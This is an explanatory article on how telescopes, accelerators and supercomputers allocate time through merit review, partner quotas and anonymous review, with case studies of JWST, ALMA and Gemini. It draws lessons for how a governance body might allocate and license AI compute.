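# Time allocation at shared scientific facilities as a model for AI compute review

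## What shared facilities allocate and why AI planners study them

Time allocation is how a scientific facility divides its running hours among the people who want to use it. Large telescopes, particle accelerators, X-ray and neutron sources, fusion experiments and public supercomputers need such a procedure because few universities or countries can afford to build one of these machines alone, and each machine can serve only a limited number of users at once. Most facilities ask experts to rank requests by scientific quality and feasibility, which is called merit review, and many reserve some time for the countries or institutions that paid for the machine. If governments gathered AI chips in shared or monitored facilities, as some have proposed, someone would likewise have to decide whose work runs.

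### Why time runs short

A telescope points at one patch of sky at a time, and an optical telescope works only at night and in decent weather. An accelerator delivers its beam to a limited number of experimental stations. Scheduling software lets a supercomputer run many jobs side by side, but a processor busy with one job cannot take another. Longer operating hours would not help much. The US Department of Energy (DOE) already runs its largest research supercomputers around the clock except for maintenance, according to the DOE Office of Science's *SC User Statistics Practices FY 2022*, and researchers still get access mainly through peer-reviewed proposals.

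Price does little to limit demand for time at shared facilities. The DOE Office of Science charges nothing to users who intend to publish their results, and recovers its full costs only from those who keep them private. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) similarly recommends in *The IUPAP Guidelines* (Europhysics News, 1996) that facilities everywhere should not normally ask visiting teams to pay towards running costs. When time is free, demand grows with the number of scientists who have an experiment worth trying.

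The supply of facility time grows slowly because the machines are expensive. The twin Keck telescopes in Hawaii had a capital cost of 405 million dollars in 2019 prices, and a typical observatory spends several percent of its capital cost on operations each year (De Becker, 2026, *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*).

The usual measure of the shortage is oversubscription, the time applicants request divided by the time available. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which provides the country's national research computers, had 19,475 units of time for 2025 on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI work. It received requests for 43,862, a ratio of 2.25. For ordinary processors the ratio that year was only 0.7, because new machines had roughly tripled the capacity. Telescopes tend to have higher ratios. De Becker lists about 5 for Keck and between 6 and 12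 for the Hubble Space Telescope, depending on the year.

Oversubscription ratios measure how hard the competition is under a given set of rules, which is not the same as how much computing or observing the science needs. De Becker points out that observatories like a high ratio because it helps them argue for funds. Applicants can also inflate it. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that researchers find their GPU needs hard to estimate and in most cases ask for more than they use. Entry rules also affect the ratio. In 2024 the Alliance raised the minimum request size, mainly to cut the number of applications.

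De Becker estimates that a few percent of telescope proposals are weak, about as many are excellent, and the remaining 80 to 90 percent are good or very good. If that is anywhere near right, a panel with five times more requests than it has time for must reject a lot of work that deserves to run, based on small differences. De Becker thinks that reviewers in this position start looking for reasons to reject. Alison Hatt, a consultant who has studied review at US facilities, concludes more radically in *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (Physics Today, 2024) that facilities should accept the best proposals, reject the worst, and draw lots for the middle. No facility had adopted the idea when the article appeared, though Hatt found managers more receptive than expected.

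### The path of a request

Telescopes, X-ray sources and supercomputers handle requests for time in much the same way. The process begins with a call for proposals, which most observatories issue once or twice a year. The call lists what is available, who may apply, the application format and the deadline. Applicants then write a few pages on the scientific question, the instrument settings they need, and why they need the amount of time they are requesting.

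Staff first check that the proposal is complete and that the applicant is eligible. People who know the machine then check whether it can do the job. At NSLS-II, an X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, only proposals that beamline staff find feasible go on to the expert panels, according to NSLS-II's *Proposal Evaluation*. Elsewhere, this check runs alongside the scientific review. At the Canadian computers, technical reviewers check whether the software is available, how efficiently the code runs on many processors, and whether the amount requested is reasonable. This technical review is the step closest to inspecting a workload (a computing job or set of jobs, such as training an AI model), although the reviewers work largely from the applicant's own description.

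Experts then rank the proposals. At telescopes, this group is usually called the time allocation committee; "allocation panel" covers its equivalents elsewhere. *Proposal Review System* describes how the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) calculates its rankings. Each field of astronomy has a panel of at least five reviewers and a chair, and at least four of them should score each proposal, with low scores being better. The observatory rescales the scores so that every panel has the same average and spread. The panel then meets, adjusts scores where members agree to, and ranks its proposals. A proposal in position R out of N receives the value 10R/N, so third place among 30 proposals earns 1.0, and third place among 15 earns 2.0. The observatory can then use these values to merge all the panels' lists into one.

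The formula treats the top tenth of proposals in one field as equal to the top tenth in every other. This stops a panel that grades generously from winning extra telescope time for its own field. It also assumes that the proposals from each field are equally good overall, which nobody checks at this stage.

At NRAO, the panel chairs then work together to fit the ranking to the available time. They weigh technical and scheduling constraints without reassessing scientific merit, and give each proposal a priority from A (almost certain to run) through B and C to D (a filler with a low chance of running), or N for no time. Computing centres can also scale requests down, because a computing request is easier to shrink than an observation. An astronomer who needs six hours to detect a faint galaxy may get nothing out of three, while a team running simulations can often run fewer of them. The Digital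 Research Alliance of Canada scales requests down according to their score and size. In 2025 it gave ordinary processor time only to applications that scored at least 2.1 out of 5, and the average score was 3.9.

At NRAO, the director formally has the final say on the expert committee's recommendations. The directors meet each semester to confirm that the process followed the rules, and the director may change the priority or hours that the committee recommended "in response to programmatic concerns", a phrase broad enough to cover many reasons.

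The staff then draw up the schedule, and the teams carry out their work. In astronomy, the successful team usually has exclusive use of its data for a year before the archive makes them public. Many facilities also ask users to report what the time produced. NICBP's *External User Policy* (2019), from Estonia's National Institute of Chemical Physics and Biophysics, requires users to submit a brief research report. When too many people want the same instrument, the institute also considers whether an applicant used earlier time effectively and published the data promptly. Past conduct therefore affects the next ranking, and most of these procedures have little other means of enforcement.

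Facilities allocate some time outside the competition. Directors keep a small fraction as discretionary time for requests that cannot wait for the next call for proposals or do not fit it. Teams that build an instrument, and countries that help pay for a telescope, may receive guaranteed hours in return. In particle physics, where hundreds of people share the data of one large experiment, the collaboration submits a proposal as a whole, and peer reviewers judge the experiment instead of each member's request. The DOE Office of Science's *Access Models* calls this collaboration access.

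### Entitlement, merit and permission

This routine combines three distinct questions. The first is who is entitled to a share, which usually depends on contribution, so a country that paid for a tenth of a telescope may expect about a tenth of the nights (its partner share). The second is whose work is best, which expert panels decide. The third is what may be done at all, which is determined by law, safety rules and governments.

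The European Commission's *European Charter for Access to Research Infrastructures* (2024), a set of non-binding guidelines, allows for all of these. It describes "excellence-driven" access, which depends exclusively on the quality, originality and feasibility of the proposal as peer reviewers judge them. It also lets a facility set quotas according to financial contributions or membership, if the facility tells users that it does so. It lists grounds on which a facility may limit access, including national security and defence, privacy, commercial sensitivity and ethics.

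Allocating time by entitlement conflicts with allocating it by merit, and official texts disagree on how to resolve the conflict. IUPAP's guidelines list four criteria for choosing experiments (scientific merit, technical feasibility, team capability and available resources) and add that a team's national affiliation should have no influence. The DOE Office of Science likewise defines a user facility as one that is open regardless of nationality. A quota for paying members conflicts with both. Facilities have nonetheless operated with this contradiction for decades and have learned a lot in practice about combining a ranking with national shares.

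The European Commission also recognises "priority-driven" access, in which a facility selects proposals partly for their relevance to a goal set in advance, such as addressing a societal challenge or a crisis. Access is strategic when a government or governing board sets the goal and grants the time outside the ordinary competition. Experts may still have a say in the selection, but someone else has chosen the goal.

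Companies, which include most large AI developers, further complicate time allocation. When a company keeps its results secret, reviewers have little to judge by the ordinary standards of science, so facilities often sell it time under a private contract. European policy is moving towards more use by companies. On 28 July 2026 the Commission adopted another charter, with six voluntary principles meant to speed up companies' access (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission adopts Charter of Access for Industrial Users to RTIs*, 2026).

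Shared facilities have the least experience with deciding whether an experiment should be allowed at all. At the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, every proposal passes an internal safety review as well as the scientific one, according to the centre's *Peer-Review Process*. The safety review is a routine check for laboratory hazards, and applicants seldom have a reason to fight it. Disputes about security do occur, but they mostly concern which people may have access, rather than which experiments nobody should perform. IUPAP, for example, has objected to governments keeping scientists out. It complained of a "disturbing international trend" towards restricting access to facilities and shared data, though it granted that nations have a legitimate need to protect critical ones.

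Unlike a project that has been refused permission, a low-ranked project can still run if there is enough capacity. A telescope project that misses the cut would run if there were more nights. In Canada in 2025, there were more ordinary processors than applicants had requested, and those whose scores were too low for an allocation could still use idle machines without one. This is sensible for science, but it would be absurd for a training run that a regulator considers dangerous, because using an otherwise idle chip doesn't make the run any safer. A permission decision has to hold whether or not anyone else wants the machine, so it can't be based on a ranking alone.

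### Why AI computing can be allocated at all

Shared scientific facilities matter to AI planners because some plans for limiting or pooling AI development would put many of the world's chips in declared facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, would allow large concentrations of chips only under monitoring and would require approval for mid-sized training runs. An authority with that power would have to judge how good each project is, whether to allow it, and how much computing to give it, all at the same time.

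Such plans are conceivable because computing power, unlike most other inputs to AI, can be allocated like telescope time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case by comparing computing power with data and algorithms. Anyone with a copy of a published algorithm can easily pass it on, and its first owner loses nothing. A chip can do only so much work at a time, so one user's share is unavailable to others, and whoever holds the chip can shut a user out, if only by unplugging it. Large installations are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A handful of firms dominate the production of advanced chips, so governments can control supply there before the chips disperse.

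Computing is easy to count as well. Chips have known speeds, and multiplying speed by running time gives an upper limit on the operations a job can have used. Research computing centres already keep accounts of this kind. In 2024, Canada's Alliance introduced a common unit that weights each GPU model by its performance, so an hour on a fast chip uses more of a user's allocation than an hour on a slow one. In the United States, researchers can apply to use AI machines through the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme. Full-scale requests require a three-page proposal (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

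The comparison with telescopes is weaker when it comes to checking what the allocated time was used for. An observatory knows where its telescope pointed and keeps the data, whereas the operator of a data centre may know only how much computing a customer used. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it, that closer monitoring would raise privacy concerns, and that developers might one day spread training over many sites. They add that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little computing. An allocation system would therefore be most effective at controlling large, centralised training runs.

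Telescope time and AI compute differ even more in their stakes than in their machines. A rejected astronomer can revise the proposal and apply again at the next call, losing perhaps a year. A government whose national champion loses a bid for computing may see a rival state pull ahead, so it has strong reason to press the reviewers, demand a guaranteed share or overrule the result. Telescopes are an easy case for expert ranking, because few ministers care which galaxy is observed first. Accelerators that depend on rival states for money, and supercomputers that serve both science and national policy, are a harder test of whether expert ranking holds when governments care who wins.

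## The James Webb Space Telescope: one anonymous competition for all

Astronomers from any country can apply for time on the James Webb Space Telescope through a single competition. NASA built the telescope with the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Canadian Space Agency (CSA), and it launched in December 2021. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore allocates its time, as it does for Hubble. Under dual-anonymous review, reviewers rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and applicants do not know who the reviewers are. ESA and the CSA are also promised a minimum share of the time, which seems to conflict with allocating it on merit.

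### From 2,930 proposals to 254

STScI divides Webb's time into yearly cycles. Cycle 5 runs from July 2026 to June 2027, and proposals were due in October 2025. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that STScI received 2,930 proposals, then a record for any major observatory. STScI disqualified 75 of them. Of the remaining 2,855, 2,568 requested observing time, for a total of 99,782 hours, when about 8,000 were available. Most of the others proposed to study data already in the archive.

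Reviewers flagged 183 proposals for possible breaches of the rules. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, the institute's science policy staff vote on each suspect proposal and the Director's Office makes the final decision. The most common fault was altered fonts, margins or templates, which disqualified 26 proposals, according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026). Breaches of anonymity and of the page limit disqualified 22 each. The formatting rule is easy to check and applies to everyone alike, although rejecting a year's work over a margin seems harsh.

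The number of hours requested determined who read a proposal:

| Size | Hours requested | Reviewed by | Accepted | Hours awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small | up to 20 | external panel | 105 | 1,116 | 1 in 9.6 |
| Small | over 20, up to 50 | discussion panel | 70 | 2,409 | 1 in 14.2 |
| Medium | over 50, up to 130 | discussion panel | 40 | 3,054 | 1 in 11.3 |
| Large | over 130 | executive committee | 10 | 1,430 | 1 in 11.1 |

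The eight external panels never meet. Their 322 members read and grade proposals on their own, and their grades determine the ranking. The 18 discussion panels had 191 members plus chairs and vice chairs. Members first submitted preliminary grades, and the panels then met by video for four days in February 2026 to discuss and regrade only the top 30 to 35 percent of their proposals. The rest were eliminated without discussion.

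The two executive committees, one for our own galaxy and one for everything beyond it, each met in person for two days. Their members are mainly the chairs and vice chairs of the discussion panels, who bring their panels' advice on the largest requests. The largest proposals therefore get the least specialised reviewers. STScI warns applicants in *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*, its guide for Cycle 6, that an executive committee may have no member who knows their subfield.

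According to the same guide, five experts read each proposal that goes to an external or discussion panel and grade it on three equally weighted criteria: its importance within its narrow field, its importance outside that field, and whether it needs Webb and can succeed. Reviewers must accept or reject a proposal as it stands. Unlike Canada's computing centres, they may not reduce its hours.

STScI gives each panel a budget of hours, called N, in proportion to the time that the panel's applicants request. Suppose that all applicants request a total of 100,000 hours and the telescope has 8,000. A panel whose proposals total 5,000 hours has 5 percent of the demand, so its N is 5 percent of 8,000, or 400 hours. If the average request is 40 hours, the panel receives 125 proposals. It discusses about 40 of them and has enough hours for about 10.

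STScI asks the panel to rank carefully down to 2N, in this example 800 hours, or the best 20 proposals. The second ten are a reserve in case a proposal above the line drops out. This can happen, for example, if two panels pick projects that would observe the same object in the same way, or if a panel finds that its top ten are all about one topic.

Dividing hours in proportion to demand gives every field roughly the same odds, and STScI does not have to decide whether planets matter more than galaxies. But a field can also gain time by asking for more. If the applicants in the example doubled their requests to 10,000 hours and no one else changed theirs, their panel's budget would rise from 400 hours to about 760. In astronomy, thousands of people apply independently, so no single team can change its field's budget much. An AI computing facility with a handful of very large applicants could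 not safely use the same formula, because one company could enlarge its own field's budget by inflating its request.

### The director's decision and the director's own time

The panels and committees make recommendations to the director of STScI, who makes the final selection. The director received the Cycle 5 recommendations on 5 March 2026, and eight days later STScI (2026) announced the selection of 254 programmes, totalling 8,009 hours of observing. Both totals match the committee's recommendations, so the director seems to have accepted the list unchanged. Engineers then check whether each winning observation will work as planned. Checking after the ranking saves a lot of work, because only a few hundred winners need it instead of all 2,930 applicants.

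The director also controls discretionary time, which astronomers can request at any point in the year, as STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* explains. For the category meant for quick follow-up of discoveries, STScI wants scientifically urgent requests, typically under 10 hours. It sends most larger requests back to the yearly competition.

The director, Jennifer Lotz, has also set aside discretionary time for a much larger project, according to STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*. Rocky Worlds, a survey that looks for atmospheres on rocky planets around small, cool stars, will receive around 500 hours over several years. That is more time than all Canadian-led proposals combined won in Cycle 5. A working group of experts had recommended the survey, but it did not have to outrank other proposals in the yearly competition. Even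 at a facility as committed to open competition as Webb, the director can decide that a goal is important enough to bypass it.

### A guaranteed minimum under anonymous review

Europe earned its place in the Webb project mostly with hardware. Under a 2007 memorandum with NASA, ESA supplied one of the main instruments, the optics of another, the Ariane 5 rocket that launched the telescope, and staff to help run it. ESA's *Europe's Contributions to the JWST Mission* describes the return as "an expectation of a minimum ESA share of 15%" of the observing time, which European astronomers would win through peer review. Canada's terms sound firmer, since the CSA says it negotiated that Canadian astronomers "shall be granted" at least 5 percent of general observing time. Both percentages are averages over the life of the mission.

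In Cycle 5, proposals led from ESA's member states won 26.5 percent of the hours, and Canadian-led proposals won 5.6 percent. Europe's share was lower than in the first cycle, when its astronomers won 30 percent by ESA's count, but still far above the minimum. These figures somewhat understate European participation because they count only the lead scientist. Europeans made up about a third of the other investigators on the winning teams.

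The reviewers did not know which proposals came from Europe or Canada, so they could not have steered time towards either. They did not need to, because enough good proposals came from both. STScI says that the normal selection process has been meeting the minimums, as it did at Hubble. European-led proposals asked for 33,669 hours, about a third of the total. They would have received less than 15 percent of the awarded time only if they had won fewer than 3.6 percent of the hours they asked for, and applicants as a whole won 8 percent. European proposals would have to do that badly year after year before the guaranteed minimum applied.

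Canada has almost no such margin. Its astronomers asked for 5,026 hours, or 5 percent of the total, the same share that the agreement guarantees. They won 445 hours, and the minimum for the cycle would have been about 400. The nine successful Canadian observing proposals averaged 49 hours each, so losing one average proposal would have put Canada just under that minimum. This is tolerable because the guarantee applies to the lifetime average, so a good year can make up for a poor one.

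If Canada's average fell below 5 percent, the panels could not correct it without giving up anonymity. The director or the agencies would have to do so afterwards, by moving a Canadian proposal ahead of one that the reviewers preferred. Such a minimum is a weak quota, because it has no effect as long as the partner's scientists would have won that much time anyway. ALMA and Gemini are much stricter, dividing their time by partner share. Governments sharing an AI facility might well want the stricter version, especially any that could pay for a tenth of the machine but had few research groups able to win a tenth of its time in open competition.

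Webb's partners also received some time outside the anonymous competition. As part of the return for Canada's contribution, the Canadian Webb science team could use up to 450 guaranteed hours in the first few years, according to the CSA's *Canadian science observation programs for the Webb Telescope*. That is about as much time as the whole country won in Cycle 5.

National politics affects Webb through its grants. US law restricts NASA from working bilaterally with China. Under an August 2026 notice from NASA and STScI, reposted by Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, proposals from teams based only in China, or only in China and the United States, will be reviewed as usual and can win telescope time, but they cannot receive funding. STScI's grants go only to US investigators anyway, so only the American members of the mixed teams lose funding. Lead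 scientists in China submitted 56 proposals in Cycle 5 and won time for 9.

### What anonymity changed

STScI introduced dual-anonymous review at Hubble in 2018 and has used it for Webb from the start. "They don't know who wrote them," the Webb scientist Heidi Hammel said of the reviewers in Connecticut Public's *Who gets to use NASA's James Webb Space Telescope?* (2022). Besides leaving out their names, applicants may not identify earlier work as their own, mention the team's expertise or say that the project is a student's thesis. In Cycle 5 STScI disqualified 22 proposals and warned 26 for breaking these rules. Together these were under 2 percent of the total, which suggests that most astronomers have learned to write this way. Reviewers check the team's expertise only after the ranking is complete, and only for the highest-ranked proposals.

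Christine Chen, who led the Webb science policy group at STScI, told Physics Today in 2024 that gender bias in Hubble's awards had dropped from about 5 percent to about 1 percent under dual-anonymous review. Students led 12 percent of the successful Webb proposals in 2023, compared with 1 to 2 percent before dual-anonymous review. B-G Andersson, who ran time allocation for the airborne observatory SOFIA, said that when proposals are anonymous, panel members keep to the science and "aren't tempted to try helping their friends".

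These before-and-after comparisons mix the effect of anonymity with everything else that changed over the same years, such as who applied and how alert reviewers had become to bias. The student comparison also involves two different telescopes. Webb has never had a general competition without anonymity, so the earlier 1 to 2 percent must come from another telescope, presumably Hubble.

Chance can also produce a gap between men's and women's success rates. If a telescope receives 1,000 proposals a year, a quarter of them led by women, and accepts a fifth, the gap in any single year would typically be about three percentage points in one direction or the other, even with perfectly fair reviewers. A drop in the gap from 5 percent to 1 percent is therefore weak evidence unless it is based on several years of data from both before and after the change. A better test would give the same proposals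 to two sets of reviewers and hide the names from only one set.

Anonymity may also do less to curb insiders' advantages than to curb prejudice from reviewers who don't know the applicant. Committee members can apply for time themselves, and in Cycle 5 their overall success rate was 10 percent, against 9 percent for everyone. But 7 of the 28 proposals that went to a member's own panel succeeded, compared with 18 of the 215 that went to other panels. At the average success rate, seven or more of those 28 would succeed only about once in a hundred times. This is one result picked from a long set of statistics for a single year, and it has an innocent explanation, since STScI chooses panellists for their strength in that subject. Still, close colleagues can often guess whose idea they are reading even when the names are removed.

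Hiding applicants' names does little harm when allocating telescope time, because a competent stranger's observation is as good as a famous group's. Someone deciding whether a company may train a powerful AI model would want to know the company's safety record, so anonymous review could at most be used to compare the scientific value of projects already permitted.

### The strain of volume

Demand for time on Webb has grown much faster than the institute's ability to review proposals. The figures below come from STScI's *JWST Observers Set World Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2023) and *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024), the Cycle 5 results, and STScI's *JWST Observer News*.

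| Cycle | Applications closed | Proposals | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | autumn 2023 | 1,931 | about 9:1 |
| 4 | autumn 2024 | 2,377 | about 9:1 |
| 5 | autumn 2025 | 2,930 | about 12:1 |
| 6 | autumn 2026 | 3,639 | 18:1 |

The ratio of hours requested to hours offered jumped to 18:1 in Cycle 6, mostly because applicants asked for 138,460 hours, 39 percent more than the year before. STScI also contributed slightly by offering 7,700 hours instead of 8,000.

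Five assessments for each of 3,639 proposals comes to about 18,000. On a committee the size of Cycle 5's, about 550 people, each member would have to write more than 30. Chen said recruiting was already difficult in 2024, when the committee needed 600 people. But STScI was mostly staying with panels then, partly because it wanted to choose its reviewers carefully.

STScI has since reduced the role of discussion panels. For Cycle 6 it moved most Small proposals to the external panels, as it explains in *JWST New Features and Updates*, and planned 12 discussion panels, down from 18. The external panels awarded about 14 percent of the observing time in Cycle 5, and under the planned division of hours they will award roughly 40 percent in Cycle 6. Much more of the telescope's time will then depend on grades that reviewers have not had to defend to colleagues, so a reviewer who misreads a proposal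 is less likely to find out.

STScI has also told the lead scientists of Cycle 6 proposals that they may have to review proposals in Cycle 7, or find a teammate who will. That would be a step towards distributed peer review, the system at ALMA and the European Southern Observatory in which applicants judge one another's proposals. The Webb users' committee made recommendations on a hybrid of the two systems in its latest report, according to STScI's *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available* (2026).

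STScI allows applicants to use generative AI tools, but since September 2025 they have had to declare any material that comes from one, according to its *JWST Call for Proposals for Cycle 5*. They must give the tool's name and version and say when and how they used it. STScI disqualifies proposals that hide this use or rely on references an AI tool made up. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because that would breach confidentiality.

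In Cycle 5, STScI disqualified nobody over AI and issued five warnings. These figures are weak evidence of how many applicants used it, because the rule depends on applicants declaring their use honestly, and reviewers see no sign of AI to report in a well-edited paragraph.

Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz ask applicants to be thoughtful about AI and say that the selection "is not a lottery" in which more entries mean better odds. They add anecdotally that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted. STScI also bans near-identical proposals in the same cycle and can reject every copy. The institute is clearly worried that AI will encourage bulk submission by making proposals easier to write, but it does not claim that AI caused the rise in the number of proposals.

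Causes other than software that drafts text are also plausible. Nearly half of the successful lead scientists in Cycle 5 had never led a Webb programme before, so the pool of users is still widening. Cycle 5 also left 2,601 proposals without an award, and the scientists who submitted them were free to try again in the next round. Drafting software makes it easier to submit another proposal, but it does not obviously explain why the average request rose from about 35 hours to 38.

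## ALMA and Gemini: telescope time divided by partner shares

Webb's partners have been winning their guaranteed minimum in open competition, so the guarantee has had little effect. At two large ground-based observatories, ALMA and Gemini, partner shares affect the result in every round. ALMA, the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array, is a group of 66 radio dishes in the desert of northern Chile. Gemini is a pair of 8-metre optical telescopes, one in Hawaii and one in Chile. Both guarantee each partner a fixed fraction of the time, but ALMA ranks all proposals together, while each Gemini country ranks its own.

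### Who holds which share

The ALMA percentages below come from the users' policies that ALMA (2026) published in March. The Gemini percentages are calculated from the hours that Gemini Observatory offered on its southern telescope from August 2025 to January 2026.

| Telescope | Partner | Share of time | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | North America | 33.75% | funding |
| ALMA | Europe | 33.75% | funding |
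| ALMA | East Asia | 22.5% | funding |
| ALMA | Chile | 10% | hosting |
| Gemini South | United States | 60.5% | funding |
| Gemini South | Canada | 15.6% | funding |
| Gemini South | Chile | 10.5% | hosting |
| Gemini South | Korea | 6.1% | funding |
| Gemini South | Brazil | 5.6% | funding |
| Gemini South | Argentina | 1.8% | funding |

Chile receives a tenth of the observing time at ALMA, and Europe, North America and East Asia split the rest in the ratio 3:3:2. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) represents its member states. The US National Science Foundation leads the North American partnership, which includes Canada, and Japan's National Institutes of Natural Sciences leads the East Asian partnership, which includes Korea. Taiwan helps fund both partnerships.

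The University of Hawaii is the host for Gemini's northern telescope and also receives 10.5 percent. The extra half percent probably comes from the director's discretionary time. According to the Canadian Astronomical Society (CASCA), the director's 5 percent comes out of the partners' shares. If the host gives up no time, its 10 hours in every 100 become 10 out of the remaining 95.5, or 10.5 percent.

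Gemini's shares have changed with its membership. In the second half of 2021, Gemini Observatory gave Korea 4.4 percent of the time on the southern telescope and Argentina 2.7 percent. Korea's share has since risen and Argentina's has fallen. The change since the founding is larger. In 1990 the US Congress capped the American contribution at half the cost or 88 million dollars, whichever was less, and the United Kingdom and Canada joined as partners. The United Kingdom has since left, and NOIRLab's *International Gemini Observatory* does not list it as a participant. The United States now holds three fifths of the time.

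Gemini's paying partners do not control all the hours in their shares. They contribute up to 10 percent to a programme with monthly deadlines, and the United States and Canada contribute up to another 20 percent to a common pool for large projects. After these and other commitments, the American committee had 548 of its 884 hours left to award in the regular 2025 round, while Chile kept all 153 of its hours.

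ESO has begun to let European teams that help develop new equipment for ALMA earn guaranteed time, up to 10 percent of Europe's hours in each yearly cycle. Their proposals must reach the same minimum rank as everyone else's, but then move ahead of others in the queue. East Asia's advisers raised concerns about the plan, and a committee reporting to the board of ALMA (2026) answered that the time comes only from Europe's share.

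### One ranking at ALMA, separate rankings at Gemini

ALMA uses distributed peer review for all but the largest requests, so each applicant team supplies a reviewer who ranks ten other proposals. According to ALMA, its staff drop each proposal's least favourable rank, average the others and put the scientific fields on a common scale to produce a single worldwide list. A separate expert committee reviews Large Programs, which need more than 50 hours on the main array of 12-metre dishes.

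The staff then build the observing queue. They place the recommended Large Programs first and work from the ranked list, taking into account the time left in each region's share, the planned arrangement of the dishes, the part of the sky to be observed and the usual weather. A high-ranked proposal can therefore miss the queue while a lower-ranked one gets in. The ALMA director approves the queue, and representatives of the four regions then give final approval.

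Accepted proposals receive a priority grade, and grade A projects may fill at most a third of the available time. ALMA (2025) balances the regions' shares separately within grade A and within grade B. Otherwise a partner could be allocated its full share, but mostly in projects that are less likely to run.

ALMA does not enforce regional balance on its smaller array of 7-metre dishes, and regional shares there were much less even than on the main array. In Cycle 12, whose results came out in September 2025, North America and Europe each requested about a third of the 7-metre hours, but North America won 44 percent of the high-priority time and Europe 21 percent. Lower-priority awards narrowed the gap. Many projects use both arrays, so the main array's quotas may also have influenced these figures.

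At Gemini, each national committee ranks the proposals from its own country and forwards a list. The Korea Astronomy and Space Science Institute's *K-GMT SP Call for Proposals / 2026B* (2026) gives the latest timetable for Korean users: proposals by 1 April, national review in the first week of May, and delivery to the international committee on 15 May. Before that committee meets, its chair merges the national lists using a fixed procedure, which Gemini Observatory says steps through each country's ranking and allocates time according to the partner shares.

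The international committee has one member from each national committee and two Gemini staff scientists, according to Gemini Observatory's *ITAC Terms of Reference* (2021). It sees only the proposals that the countries forward, settles clashes between programmes, and recommends where to cut the merged list. If two countries have chosen the same observation, the committee first encourages the teams to collaborate. If they refuse, the observatory can take the data once and give them to both teams.

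National ranking suits partners that don't want foreigners judging their scientists, and it would probably appeal to governments sharing an AI facility for the same reason. It also makes some competitions very small. In the regular 2025 round, Argentina's committee had only 23.7 hours to award on the southern telescope, or a few nights.

### Charging joint projects and correcting imbalances

Most large astronomy projects have members in several countries, so observatories need a rule for whose share the time comes from. ALMA counts an ordinary project's time entirely against the region of its principal investigator, the scientist who leads it. The investigator's institution determines the region, regardless of nationality. For Large Programs, ALMA splits the time among the regions of the principal investigator and any co-leaders. If each leader counts equally, a 100-hour programme led from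 Germany, with co-leaders in Japan, Chile and the United States, would use 25 hours of each region's share. Investigators in Taiwan can choose a joint affiliation that counts half their time against East Asia's share and half against North America's.

Scientists outside the partnership can also apply. All four regions give up time for them in proportion to the regions' shares, up to 5 percent of the total, and North America provides any time above that.

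The leader's address determines which region's share the telescope time comes from, so a European team could try to improve its odds by naming a colleague in Chile as leader. ALMA forbids teams to submit the same proposal under different regions and threatens sanctions for deliberately giving a false affiliation. Chile also has its own rules on who may use its share. A real collaboration can still choose the leader whose region has the most time to spare.

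Gemini splits joint projects between countries from the start. In 2004, Perlmutter's *SNLS and the Nature of Dark Energy from Type Ia Supernovae* requested 60 hours from the partners combined, including 10 from the United States. The team also applied to the United Kingdom and Canada. Each country contributes only the time it agreed to, but the team must persuade several committees, any of which can leave the project short of time. The request listed 10 hours as the minimum useful American contribution, so the American committee could not reduce it without undermining the project.

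Observed hours also differ from allocated hours because of bad weather, breakdowns and unfinished projects. ALMA therefore tries to balance the regions over two-year periods, counting the hours that the main array spent on valid observations. Data that fail the basic quality checks do not count against a region's time, but observations that the investigator set up wrongly do. Small imbalances have still built up over the years. Writing for ALMA's scientific advisory committee in *ASAC Fall 2025 Report*, Milam (2025) welcomed measures to correct them and asked the observatory to track how much of each region's time goes to completed projects.

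Gemini's international committee reports on the historical balance between partners. *Gemini and JCMT TAC procedures*, a 2004 message to ALMA's scientific advisers, described another form of carry-over that Gemini had just adopted. A project in the top band of the merged list could stay in the queue for up to two more semesters if its national committee agreed. A joint project needed the agreement of every partner involved.

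### A worked example

Suppose a facility has 100 units of time and three members, A, B and C, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 units. They submit five requests, and one set of reviewers scores each request out of 10.

| Request | Score | Units | Pure ranking | Strict shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9.2 | 40 | funded | funded |
| B1 | 9.0 | 30 | funded | funded |
| A2 | 8.8 | 30 | rejected only if time runs out: funded | rejected |
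| B2 | 7.0 | 20 | rejected | rejected |
| C1 | 6.5 | 20 | rejected | funded |
| Units used | | | 100 | 90 |

Under pure ranking, A2 takes the last 30 units, so A ends up with 70 and C gets nothing. Under strict shares, A has 10 units left after A1. A2 needs 30, so it doesn't fit, and C1 runs despite its much lower score. A's last 10 units go unused because no remaining request is small enough.

The facility could trim A2 to 10 units, which might work for a set of simulations but not for a single long exposure. It could also let A carry the 10 units into next year. More boldly, it could balance shares over two years by funding A1, B1 and A2 now and recording that A owes C 20 units. Next year A and B would each be entitled to 30 units and C to 40. The best requests would run this year, and every member would still get its full share over the two years, provided that C has 40 units of worthwhile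 work next year. If C's requests still score 6.5, the facility will only have postponed the problem. ALMA has less room to do this than its two-year target suggests, because it also balances the high-priority grades within each cycle.

Gemini's method would produce the same result as strict shares, but nobody would see the gap between 8.8 and 6.5, because A's committee would not have scored C1 and C's would not have scored A2. ALMA's common list at least lets its staff see when a quota displaces a better-ranked proposal.

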